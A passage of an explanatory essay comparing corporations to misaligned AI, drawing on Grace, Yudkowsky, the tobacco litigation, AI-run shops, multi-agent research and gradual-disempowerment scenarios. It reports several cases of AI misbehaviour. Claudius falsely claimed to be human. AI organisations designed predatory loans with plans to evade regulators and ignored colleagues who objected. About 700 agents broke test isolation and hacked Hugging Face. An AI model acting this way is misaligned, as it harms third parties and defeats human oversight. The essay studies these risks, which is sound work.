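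Gans is probably right about Facebook's reasons, but they barely weaken the structural claim. A paperclip maximiser would also close one factory if it could make more paperclips in another. Facebook may not care about advertisements themselves and still judge every option by how much money it would make.

Gans's objections about power matter more. Chiang had written that the big technology firms escape antitrust scrutiny because they don't raise prices for consumers, and that it is almost impossible to run a business online without Google. Gans answered that many businesses operate online without Google. He also said that Google and Facebook meet the usual criteria for monopolies in their main markets and attract a good deal of scrutiny as a result, which he was convinced limits how far they use their power. If so, a company can be as single-minded as Chiang said and still not behave like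 the strawberry picker, because other people stop it.

### If companies are misaligned, why are we still here?

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. Companies can do things that no individual can, and their goals differ from ours, yet humanity has lived with them for centuries and has mostly grown richer. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, which appeared a few years before Chiang's essay, said that profit-maximising firms add a lot of value to the world but also harm people in many important cases.

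The AI researcher Katja Grace turned this into a logical test in 2022, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She summarised the usual case for expecting an AI catastrophe in three steps:

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals.
2. If they do, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe.
3. Such systems will be able to take control of the future from people, either suddenly or by gradually gathering power and resources.

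Grace then replaced "AI systems" with "corporations" and found that most of the reasons still applied. Companies that pursue goals make more money. Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about and give it to a company as its objective. A company that aims only at revenue may do well for a while, and then have enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. Companies can also draw on more intelligence than individuals can, so they should gain power faster. The argument proves too much, because it implies that companies will ruin the future, and hardly anyone believes that they will.

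She accepted that there may be good reasons why companies haven't destroyed the world. They consist of people, who can rein them in somewhat, and they may not be clever or coherent enough. But she argued that anyone who relies on such reasons has to include them in the argument about AI, so that we can check whether they apply to companies but not to AI. She thought existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but did not see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

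Her challenge is useful because it shows which steps need more support. The first step is true enough of companies, but the second is much too strong, because most companies get their revenue by selling people things they want, and so need living customers. Grace imagined AI systems that try to maximise Amazon's market share while more or less obeying the law. In her scenario, people would buy enormous quantities of goods and might wonder whether it was too much, but killing everyone would never be the best way to sell more. An AI that wanted paperclips would not need customers. So the second step depends on whether an AI's goals would still require people to be alive and reasonably content.

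The third step fails for companies because none of them is more powerful than the rest of humanity. Even the largest employs a tiny fraction of the world's population. As a company grows, its staff spend more time coordinating, pull in different directions and find it harder to keep secrets. An AI system might become far more capable without hiring anyone. This seems the best answer to Grace, but it requires separate evidence for a premise missing from her summary, that some AI system, or several working together, will become capable enough to overpower everyone else.

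*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to using companies as the example. The governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company, so anyone who wants to know how dangerous powerful organisations can be should look at them. Governments have built large stockpiles of nuclear weapons and have apparently come close to using them many times. Some have seized great power over their own people, with disastrous results. Companies may have a better record partly because governments would never let them own nuclear weapons. The reply argues that if people on another Earth, where no organisation is larger than a family, asked us whether to form bigger ones, it would be a mistake to tell them only about companies.

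The author thinks it is unclear whether the record of governments supports the case for AI risk or undermines it. That record does seem to make Grace's example less comforting. No government has ended humanity, but some have killed millions of people, and avoiding a nuclear war because one officer doubted his instruments is poor evidence that powerful organisations are safe. Her logical point still holds, because governments also have goals that differ from ours and we are still here.

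AI Impacts' 2024 list *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* puts the hopeful view more positively. Companies are more competent than any one person, yet people avoid being overpowered by them. People might handle AI in the same way, by keeping track of which systems deserve trust and making them compete for users. A reader replied on LessWrong that some companies plainly could threaten humanity if nobody kept them in check, though he couldn't say exactly how. Someone else asked whether the same checks would be available for AI. He hoped so, but observed that multinational companies already hire teams of accountants to find gaps in the tax laws, and that an organisation with a vast supply of intelligence could search for gaps in any rule.

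Both sides in that exchange agree that companies are safe to live with only because something restrains them. That safety is evidence that the restraints work, but it shows little about how companies would behave without them.

### What holds a company back

Yudkowsky compared the abilities of companies and a paperclip maximiser in an Arbital article. Most of the differences he listed come down to five restraints. As of late 2026, only some of these restraints still apply to AI systems.

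Yudkowsky wrote that even tobacco companies consist entirely of people who might object to becoming paperclips. Employees also have personal reasons for caution. A company might profit from having a rival's chief executive murdered, but the people who arranged the murder would risk prison and receive only part of the benefit. This restraint exists because employees have lives outside the company, whereas an AI system has no family and no fear of prison. Developers train their systems to refuse many harmful requests, which can have the same effect as an employee's refusal, but only to the extent that the training has worked. For now, the companies that run these systems have human staff who can object or switch the systems off, so the restraint has weakened but not disappeared.

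**Rivals of similar ability.** A company is restrained by other companies of its own size, alliances of larger ones, governments, trading partners and public opinion. AI systems still face this kind of restraint. Several developers have systems of broadly similar ability, and every system depends on electricity, computers and buildings that people control. Yudkowsky worries that this could change quickly. A two-month lead over the next-best AI project is small at human speed, but it could become enormous if the leading system learned to think much faster and to improve itself. Rivals would therefore stop restraining an AI if the next three restraints all failed at once in one place.

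A company can't think faster than its people do. AI systems already exceed this limit in work done entirely on a computer. In one example from Google DeepMind's report, they converted a 500,000-line program in under two weeks. They are still held back when they must wait for a laboratory result, a delivery or somebody's signature.

Companies are restrained by being unable to duplicate their best engineers. This restraint doesn't apply to AI, because anyone who has a trained model's files can run as many copies as their computers can handle. The copies might not cooperate as perfectly as Yudkowsky imagined. Two copies with the same training but different instructions may still get in each other's way, as two loyal employees in different departments can. He also noted that an AI could apply one bigger brain to problems that people can't divide up, such as Go.

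Companies can reorganise, but they can't redesign their employees' brains. Yudkowsky observed that when they try to improve how they think, they tend to end up with more bureaucracy. This limit applies less to AI systems, because they already write code for the developers who build their successors. People still pay for the computers and decide what to train. One of the main disagreements about AI risk is how much faster AI would improve without people involved.

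Yudkowsky also lists a difference in goals, which is that a paperclip maximiser really does want to kill everyone who opposes it and use their atoms. He and others imagined it that way, so this isn't evidence that any real AI wants the same. The five restraints concern only what an agent could get away with, so someone who expects a catastrophe still has to argue separately that AI systems will have goals that make them want to try.

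Yudkowsky suggested that a paperclip maximiser might solve protein folding, the problem of how a chain of amino acids takes its shape, and then use the knowledge to build organisms of its own. As another LessWrong reader of *Ten arguments* remarked, AI that can predict the shapes of proteins already exists. But it predicts shapes for the scientists who use it, and does nothing with them itself. The ability gave the program no advantage over people because it had no goal that required one.

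### Fifty years of cigarettes

The tobacco industry is a test of how well these restraints work on companies. In 1939 the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published a paper linking smoking with lung cancer, and an article in a leading American medical journal confirmed the link in 1950. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how the chief executives of the biggest American tobacco companies responded in 1954 by setting up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, the head of a public-relations firm. Hill had persuaded them that it was better to pay for science than to shun it. By funding research and encouraging sceptics, they could keep the question looking open and reassure smokers.

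Ten years later the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking received enormous publicity, but the campaign went on. The federal government sued the companies in 1999 under a law against organised crime. In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them. According to SourceWatch's *The U.S. Government's racketeering case against Big Tobacco*, she found that they had known for fifty years or more that smoking caused disease while repeatedly denying it, and that they had hidden research showing that nicotine is addictive. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al* reports that she also found they would probably break the law again. She ordered them to publish corrections in newspapers and on television. Appeals lasted until 2010, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled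 the Tobacco Industry* reports that the corrections appeared in 2017 and 2018, more than sixty years after the committee began its work.

The tobacco case fits Chiang's structural claim well, since the companies kept selling a product they knew was killing their customers. It also shows the limits of Grace's point that companies need customers, because a smoker can buy cigarettes for thirty years before dying from them. But it doesn't fit Chiang's idea that companies lack insight. The companies understood the danger and spent money to stop other people from understanding it, which is closer to Alexander's account of Facebook.

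It fits the idea of a slow AI less well. A small group of executives and their adviser chose the strategy, so nobody had to discover a hidden corporate goal. But the strategy lasted far longer than any of their careers. New executives inherited it, and any who told the truth alone would probably have lost sales to competitors who kept quiet. Both the original decision and the pressure to continue it are needed to explain fifty years of denial.

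Two of the restraints on companies, their employees and their rivals, did very little. Any employees who objected did not end the campaign. Yudkowsky is probably right that people would refuse to help turn themselves into paperclips, but a cigarette harms someone else, slowly, and never with certainty in any particular case. Rival companies did not keep one another honest either, because they all benefited from doubt and set up the committee together. Rivals can restrain a company or an AI only if their goals differ from its goals, and the goals of AI systems trained in similar ways may not differ.

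Pressure from outside the industry worked. Scientists whom the companies did not control found the link with cancer, and a government more powerful than the companies took them to court. The companies were no faster than the courts, but their money and skill at causing delay held off a final judgement for decades. Outsiders could also easily understand their methods once the evidence was available, which might not be true of a plan by an AI much cleverer than any lawyer. Despite the delay, the companies remained subject to the law. They published the corrections after losing their last appeal, whereas nobody expects a paperclip maximiser to obey a court order.

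### What follows for AI

The comparison with companies gives us good reason to doubt that an AI's goals are less worrying if it understands what people want. A LessWrong reader of *Ten arguments* wrote that worries about AI systems' goals were more convincing before language models, which now have a sophisticated understanding of what people want. The tobacco executives also had such an understanding, and they used it to reassure smokers. Understanding what people value allows a company or an AI to serve them well, but whether it does depends on its goals.

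It also supports Grace's view that an agent can be powerful and have bad goals without ending the world. We can reasonably apply this view to AI systems that still have strong rivals, depend on people and work under human supervision, but it becomes less relevant as those conditions disappear. We could infer that a superintelligence would be no more dangerous than a company only if we assumed it had a company's restraints, and AI systems already lack the restraint on copying.

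The danger from companies is also no reason to dismiss the danger from AI. Arbital calls it derailing to argue that companies are the real danger, unless someone has first shown that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely. Evidence that tobacco companies lied for fifty years is a reason to regulate them. It should change our estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe only through what we learn from it about the companies that build AI.

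A reader of Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, argued that Chiang's worries about capitalism are part of the problem of AI risk, because companies that care mainly about money are the most likely to build a very powerful AI. A developer that has fallen behind may release a system before testing it properly, for much the same reason that a garage with a competitor across the road passes a car that should have failed inspection.

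## What changes when a company's workers are AI systems?

Employees limit what a company can do. They work at human speed, the company can't copy its best ones, and some object when they think it is doing wrong. Companies now give some of their work to AI agents, programs built on language models that can take a series of actions, such as searching the web, writing code or sending email, to finish a task. A company staffed mostly by agents would escape some of the limits that make today's companies a poor model of superintelligence, but it might also lose the employees whose objections restrain it.

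### Workers that a firm can copy

In a January 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what a company would look like if all its workers and managers were AIs. He thought people paid too much attention to how clever each AI would be. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he put more weight on the advantages AIs have as a group because they are digital and people can copy them, merge them and run more of them whenever they like.

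A company can copy an AI worker instead of hiring and training another. The morning baker in the earlier example had a feel for dough that she couldn't put into words, so each of her successors had to learn it again. A firm with one AI agent that handles insurance claims well can run a thousand copies of it the next day. Genewein and colleagues point out that the copies can include the agent's memories as well as its code, so they start with what it learned on the job. Engineers can also average the changes that experience makes to each copy and give the result to all of them, so the copies can keep learning from one another.

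Yudkowsky argues that the effects of selection among firms can't accumulate because firms can't copy their senior people. This argument is weaker for a firm staffed by AI systems, because its chief executive and all its other workers could be copied. But a firm can copy a bad practice, such as the kind of misleading sales pitch that El and Zou's models learned, as accurately as a good one.

Communication would also get easier. A human chief executive who talked to each of 50,000 employees for ten minutes a year would need more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in a fairly literal sense talk to everyone, so the firm would need fewer layers of managers to pass messages up and down. The firm would still have to combine the 50,000 conversations into a decision, but that is easier for a system that can read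 several books in seconds than for Radner's clerks, who read one figure at a time.

Faster workers can use more information as well as finish sooner. In Meagher and colleagues' model, a firm facing noise of 20 and volatility of 25 did best by acting on a single report, with an average squared error of 20. If agents combined reports 100 times as fast, demand would have a hundredth of the time to drift between steps, so volatility would be 0.25. The firm would then do best with 64 reports, and its error would fall to about 1.8. This assumes that the reports themselves arrive quickly, which is more likely for online sales than for a harvest.

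Genewein and colleagues treat companies staffed by AI systems as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Drawing on List and Pettit's theory of group agency, they suggest that many AI agents could form a group agent, such as a fully automated corporation, with beliefs and goals distinct from those of its members. Someone might design such a group agent, or it might emerge as AI agents trade services.

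List and Pettit's theorem applies to AI agents as well as people, so three agents with different information could face the same dilemma as the sawmill's directors. But three copies of one model that read the same reports will usually agree, and then the group's judgements are the same as each member's. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much such copies gain by working together, since human groups seem to benefit from members who are good at different things.

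### What limits the size of an AI firm

Three economists and AI researchers working with Google DeepMind built a model of this problem. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate two abilities that people often run together. Competence is how good workers are at tasks such as coding and writing. Coordination is how well they work with one another. In the paper's main example, a firm of m workers produces, per worker,

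L · e^(1.75m/(1+m)) · (1+m)^c · 1/(1+m)

L is the firm's competence and c is its average level of coordination. The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly and then levels off. The third is what each worker gains by building on colleagues' work, and the last is the attention each worker loses as the number of colleagues grows. If c is below 1, output per worker peaks at 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 workers.

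| Average coordination (c) | Best number of workers |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The formula for a firm's best size doesn't include competence. If the best size is six workers, replacing them with six geniuses makes the firm more productive, but the best size is still six. Better coordination raises the best size, and once c, the measure of coordination, passes 1, a bigger firm always produces more per worker. If agents coordinate that well, Imas and colleagues expect one giant AI firm to take over any market with enough demand. They admit the formula is somewhat ad hoc, and they present the results as consequences of their assumptions rather than as forecasts.

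In the model, a team of people could also beat an AI that is better than the average person. Suppose coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. The firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which is low if either average is low, so a team of coders has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each task, so its competence is 5. A firm of six produces 13.8 per worker with the mixed team, compared with 5.0 with only coders. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence. A firm can't get it by running more copies of one AI model, because all the copies are weak at the same things.

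They think AI systems are still poor at coordinating. They cite OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who in September 2026 credited teamwork between agents with less than 10% of recent breakthroughs in frontier AI. He credited the rest to single agents that can work on a problem for a long time.

### When a team beats one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked independently and the system only collected their answers. In the second, a lead agent assigned the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated with one another, and the fourth combined a leader with debate. The study covered 260 combinations in all, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. A team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member had less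 computing to work with. The study therefore tests the effect of organisation rather than of extra computing, whereas a firm that replaces one agent with ten usually pays for more computing too.

The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over the models.

| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Research on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
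| Office work | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line jobs | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 57% | 35% | 17% |

On average, working in a team changed performance by −0.3%, but this average includes a gain of 81% in financial analysis and a loss of 70% in a crafting game. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news about a merger while another read the company's official filings and a third assessed the effect on its operations. The leader then combined the results. A single agent did these tasks one after another and covered less. In the crafting game, making a wall takes three steps in a fixed order. Teams had one agent look up the recipe and another check the stock, though any agent could have seen both at once, and then used up their budget sending each other this information.

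Aircraft design and Go differ in the same way. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain and coordination still takes effort. But teams did slightly better than a single agent at office work, where one agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and gained almost nothing on command-line jobs, where one agent succeeded 34% of the time. The results for software and command-line jobs came from only 20 tasks per combination, so small differences there mean little.

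Mistakes spread further in teams of AI agents. By one measure, agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a leader checked the work. Sah and Stiglitz showed why a second reviewer helps, but their calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, and copies of one AI model are likely to make the same mistakes.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that teams of small models perform steadily worse as agents are added. Teams of larger models improve up to a certain size. Beyond that, their accuracy falls sharply on reasoning tasks but less on questions that mainly test knowledge.

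*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) suggests that a firm can often replace a team of AI agents with a single agent that has a library of written skills. The single agent can come close to the team's performance with less delay and at lower cost. But it starts to choose the wrong skill when the library gets too large, especially if many skills are similar. Sorting the skills into groups, somewhat like a company's departments, helps.

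In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) argues that organising AI agents like a human firm is often a mistake. He compared seven ways of organising agents on 8,000 simulated tasks and some real ones. Those that imitated human committees and hierarchies often did worse than those in which all the agents worked from one shared record. Each handover between agents loses some context, and agents that debate may agree only because they share the same errors. Liu calls agent teams a partial analogue of organisations because they divide work and follow routines but have no careers, loyalties or moral responsibility. Much of his evidence comes from a simulation whose rules he wrote, so it is better evidence of how these problems could arise than of how often they do.

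OpenAI researchers who run thousands of agents on open mathematical problems have found it hard to make them work together productively, according to Imas and colleagues. In training, the agents easily fall into working independently instead of dividing up the work. Yet mathematical proof should suit teams of agents better than most work. A long proof divides well because each lemma has an exact statement, so an agent can use it without knowing how another agent proved it. A proof-checking program can also reject a faulty step at once, so errors don't spread. Few companies have work this easy to check, since no program can check, for example, whether a shop has ordered the right amount of bread.

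### Shops with AI managers

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI-safety start-up, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and for a time it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and new colleagues. Claudius then expanded to vending machines in New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

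One of the colleagues was an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash, whose job was to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and sometimes chatted with Claudius all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of Cash. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, so Cash was a poor check on Claudius. An agent that only designed merchandise was more useful, because its job was clearly separate.

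Requiring Claudius to follow procedures helped most. When a customer asked for a new product, it had to look up prices and delivery times before answering. Anthropic concluded that bureaucracy gives a business a kind of institutional memory, which is similar to Nelson and Winter's view of routines. But people still had to intervene. Claudius offered someone a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and both agents were ready to sign an onion contract that a 1958 law prohibits.

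Andon Labs has since opened businesses that serve the public. According to Fortune (2026), each has a lead agent that oversees other agents for purchasing, customers and deliveries, while people do the physical work. In San Francisco, the company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 with instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate report that $60,000 was left by September 2026 and that the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store".

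A café in Stockholm run by an AI agent called Mona has done no better. It opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of $21,000, and within about a month it had spent more than $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona set up the electricity, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI alone cost at least as much as the café took in.

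A computer can store every order a café has ever placed, but this gives an AI agent an advantage only if it looks up the records. Andon Labs blamed some of Mona's odd orders on the agent forgetting what it had already bought, once the record no longer fitted into the text it could consider at one time. Luna forgot an attendance policy it had written. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs formally employs all the shop's workers and guarantees their pay.

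These trials are poor evidence about whether AI could run a company well. Each is a single business, many new cafés run by people also lose money, and nobody opened an identical shop with a human manager for comparison. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was no longer among the best models by late 2026. The trials do show that an agent can handle most of a manager's separate tasks, from permits to job interviews, before it can keep them consistent over several months. Andon Labs expects more people to try handing a business over to agents, and in September it announced Pion, a service that lets customers do so.

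### Well-behaved agents, badly behaved firm

Claudius's faults were mostly those of an employee who wants to please. A more worrying possibility is that agents that behave well alone might behave badly as a company. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Anthropic by giving the same 12 tasks to single agents and to AI organisations, using the same model for both. It defines an AI organisation as several agents that have different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal.

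In ten of the tasks, a client asked a consultancy for a plan to raise profits or cut costs. Each situation was based on a real case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. The organisation's managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles, with instructions to simulate a discussion between them. Another AI model then gave each proposal two scores from 1 to 7, one for business value and one for how well it followed the principles that Anthropic trains its models on. Shen and colleagues call the second an ethics score, though they don't claim that it measures ethics in any wider sense.

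The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager divided up the work and programmers approved one another's code. One task was to recommend the 50 news articles that would get the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to get more. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them. For both tasks, Shen and colleagues could run the finished program and count the false articles it recommended or the sepsis cases it missed.

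With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations of AI agents scored higher on business and lower on ethics, on average, than single agents. In one consultancy task, a regional bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 and 0.35. According to Shen and colleagues' summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, the single agent said that targeting the most profitable customers would be predatory lending, and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances instead. The organisation proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and offering them 18-month loans that would refinance automatically, with a compliance plan to keep regulators from looking too closely. Countrywide Financial, the lender in the real case behind the task, had paid $335 million for steering minority borrowers into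 more expensive loans.

Across the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organisations on the seven-point ethics scale. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals counted as perfectly ethical. When Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. For a plan to sell more painkillers, for example, single agents averaged 5.16 and organisations 3.42.

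An AI judge might give higher scores to cautious wording, so the researchers also asked crowdworkers, who were not experts in ethics or law, to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the crowdworkers gave the organisations' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. The AI judge had given 0.42 and 0.85, so the crowdworkers' gap was somewhat smaller but still large.

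The transcripts suggest that the division of labour was one cause. An agent assigned only to search the web or project next year's income did so without asking what the plan was for, whereas a single agent was given the whole problem. Something similar happened with the news articles. Single agents combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for articles with headlines in capitals, in 30 of 50 runs, while teams relied on the language model alone in 37 of 50.

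The other cause was that objections had no effect. Some agents in the consultancy raised ethical concerns by email. Their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to the objectors, so the final proposal came from the agents who had no objection. Among the programmers, a reviewer who had built a more balanced ranking system approved a colleague's plan that maximised false news, without mentioning the difference. Shen and colleagues suggest that a reviewer may even make things worse if each agent assumes that another is responsible for checking.

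All this happens in human companies too, and it weakens the hope that agents' refusals could replace employees' consciences, because an agent's refusal has no effect if the others can leave it off the mailing list. The case also resembles the discursive dilemma, in that the group reaches a conclusion its members would probably reject if they considered the whole question. But the sawmill's directors all considered the whole question and voted on it, while most agents in the AI consultancy never considered it.

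Shen and colleagues tried 90 randomly chosen organisations of 3 to 16 agents and found that hierarchy, size and who could email whom made little difference, while the choice of model mattered much more. They repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety when working as an agent. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far organisations fell behind single agents on ethics and how far they got ahead on business.

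| Task | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 | Business lead, Opus 4.1 | Business lead, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Sepsis | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| News | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The organisations' lead in business nearly disappeared along with the ethics gap. This suggests that much of the older organisations' lead came from doing things a single agent wouldn't do, rather than from better teamwork. On the news task, both single agents and teams recommended fewer false stories with the newer model, but the gap between them stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps as large as those of Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed no consistent gap, partly because its single agents also scored low on ethics.

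Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit and good conduct conflict, so their figures don't measure how often AI organisations misbehave in ordinary work. Developers have also replaced these models since, and the improvement with Opus 4.5 shows how quickly the gap can change. A more recent incident suggests that groups of newer agents can do harm by cooperating in ways nobody authorised, unlike the consultancy's agents, which failed because they ignored one another. Imas and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. The agents found a shared storage area and turned it into a message board, where they exchanged 70,000 messages and came to share false beliefs about how the test would mark them. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

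### If every AI serves its owner

The same puzzle arises for a whole economy. In a 2021 LessWrong post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a scenario he called the production web. Companies start using software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find it can do most of their jobs. Firms that automate faster win customers from those that don't, until software runs companies at every level, including chief executive. Automated firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing then trade mostly with one another, because they can agree on deals faster than people can read them.

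At first people get richer. But the companies' dealings become too complicated for anyone to tell whether they still benefit humanity or only keep it satisfied. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on these companies for their basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies keep producing more and gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

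This can happen without any single AI planning it. Critch calls the cause a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that leads to the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. If one board refuses to automate, a competitor takes its customers. This is Alchian's argument about selection, except that the surviving companies no longer need human workers or, eventually, human customers.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on aligning AI with its users' intentions, questioned the story in the discussion below the post. He asked, in effect, how the whole system could go wrong if each AI really serves its owner, since the companies belong to people who don't want to suffocate. A shareholder with a loyal and very capable AI could ask it whether the company's plans would eventually kill her, and tell it to stop or to use the profits to protect her. If the AI deceived or ignored her,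 it would be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and competition between companies would not be the root of the problem.

This is a good objection to the story's ending, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to. Suppose that loyal AIs run a hundred fishing fleets. Each owner wants fish to remain in ten years, but if one fleet holds back, the other ninety-nine catch what it leaves, so every AI can serve its owner faithfully while the fish run out. Loyal AIs would also be skilled at warning their owners and negotiating a quota, and the owners would have good reason to accept one. Capable AI might therefore solve such problems more often than people do now, if someone can enforce the quota against fleets that cheat.

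A company can also benefit its owners while harming other people. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the AI consultancy served the bank better than the single agent did, but in a way that would have harmed the bank's poorest borrowers. Christiano's question is hardest to answer when the harm falls on the owners themselves. People who own no shares have no AI company working for them, so they have to rely on the law or on companies needing them as workers or customers.

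### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the need for human workers protects people more than we usually notice. Companies treat workers tolerably partly because they can't run without them. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, so they have reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. People also have influence through voting and shopping, but Kulveit and colleagues think these work as well as they do partly because people can also strike, resign or refuse to cooperate. If AI does the work, that pressure disappears, even if the AI always follows orders.

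They expect the loss to spread from one institution to another. Companies that earn money without human workers can spend it lobbying for laws that suit them, and a government that gets most of its taxes from such companies has more reason to listen to them than to voters. Among other examples, they point to oil states, whose rulers depend less on taxing their citizens and often give them less say. The comparison partly supports their argument, but Norway was already a firm democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions built while people were still needed can survive after that need fades, at least for half a century.

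People whose work isn't needed don't always lose their influence, either. Pensioners produce little for the economy, yet governments in many rich countries court them more eagerly than the young, because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners themselves. No society has yet tried to keep its institutions responsive when hardly anyone works, so the examples of Norway and pensioners can't show whether it is possible.

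When the paper appeared, the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made much the same objection that Christiano had made to Critch. He doubted that people would lose control in this way if developers could align each AI with its users' intentions at little extra cost, since people could then ask their AIs for advice and act on it. He was more worried that a few people might use AI to seize power. A small group that wants to take over a country today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to obey it, and some of them may refuse. If aligned AI systems did those jobs, they would obey whoever controlled them. The takeover Greenblatt fears would then be a case of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which an institution stops serving most people because it no longer depends on them.

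It is also uncertain how much warning people would get. Imas and colleagues model two ways in which firms might stop employing human specialists. When AI gets better at tasks, firms that employ both people and AI replace the people a few at a time. When AI gets better at coordinating, the specialists keep their jobs until all-AI firms become cheaper than all-human firms. In the model's example, employment falls from twelve specialists to none at that point. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that steady employment isn't reliable evidence that companies will keep needing people.

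For now, AI-run companies still depend on people. Luna needs clerks, Claudius needed people to stock its shelves and get it out of bad deals, and the AI-run shops all have human owners who can close them. Christiano's objection depends on those owners, because an AI can't serve its owner's interests if it has no owner. If the law ever let an AI-run company exist with no people owning or controlling it, nobody would be in a position to ask it to stop.

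## Can the rules that restrain companies restrain AI?

People other than its owners can also stop a company. Courts can fine it, inspectors can read its records, and employees can tell a newspaper what it is doing. People developed these methods over centuries of living with organisations more powerful than any individual. List thinks that what philosophers have learned about such organisations offers a template for governing AI. He even suggests that we could count group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, since both are non-biological, goal-directed agents.

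Fines and prison sentences work because people want to keep their money and stay out of prison. These methods may not work on an AI system, which may have no comparable desires for the law to act on.

### What each tool acts on

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose founder hands most of the work to AI agents. One agent collects data from websites, perhaps against their terms of use. Another searches patents for ideas, and a third writes forecasts for investors that may be optimistic enough to count as fraud. The agents have no legal personality, so a court can pursue only the founder, and it may struggle to hold the founder liable for things that nobody ordered or checked.

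All the usual tools for restraining a company still apply when it uses AI. The table shows what those tools might act on in the AI system itself.

| Tool | What it acts on in a company | Nearest counterpart in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
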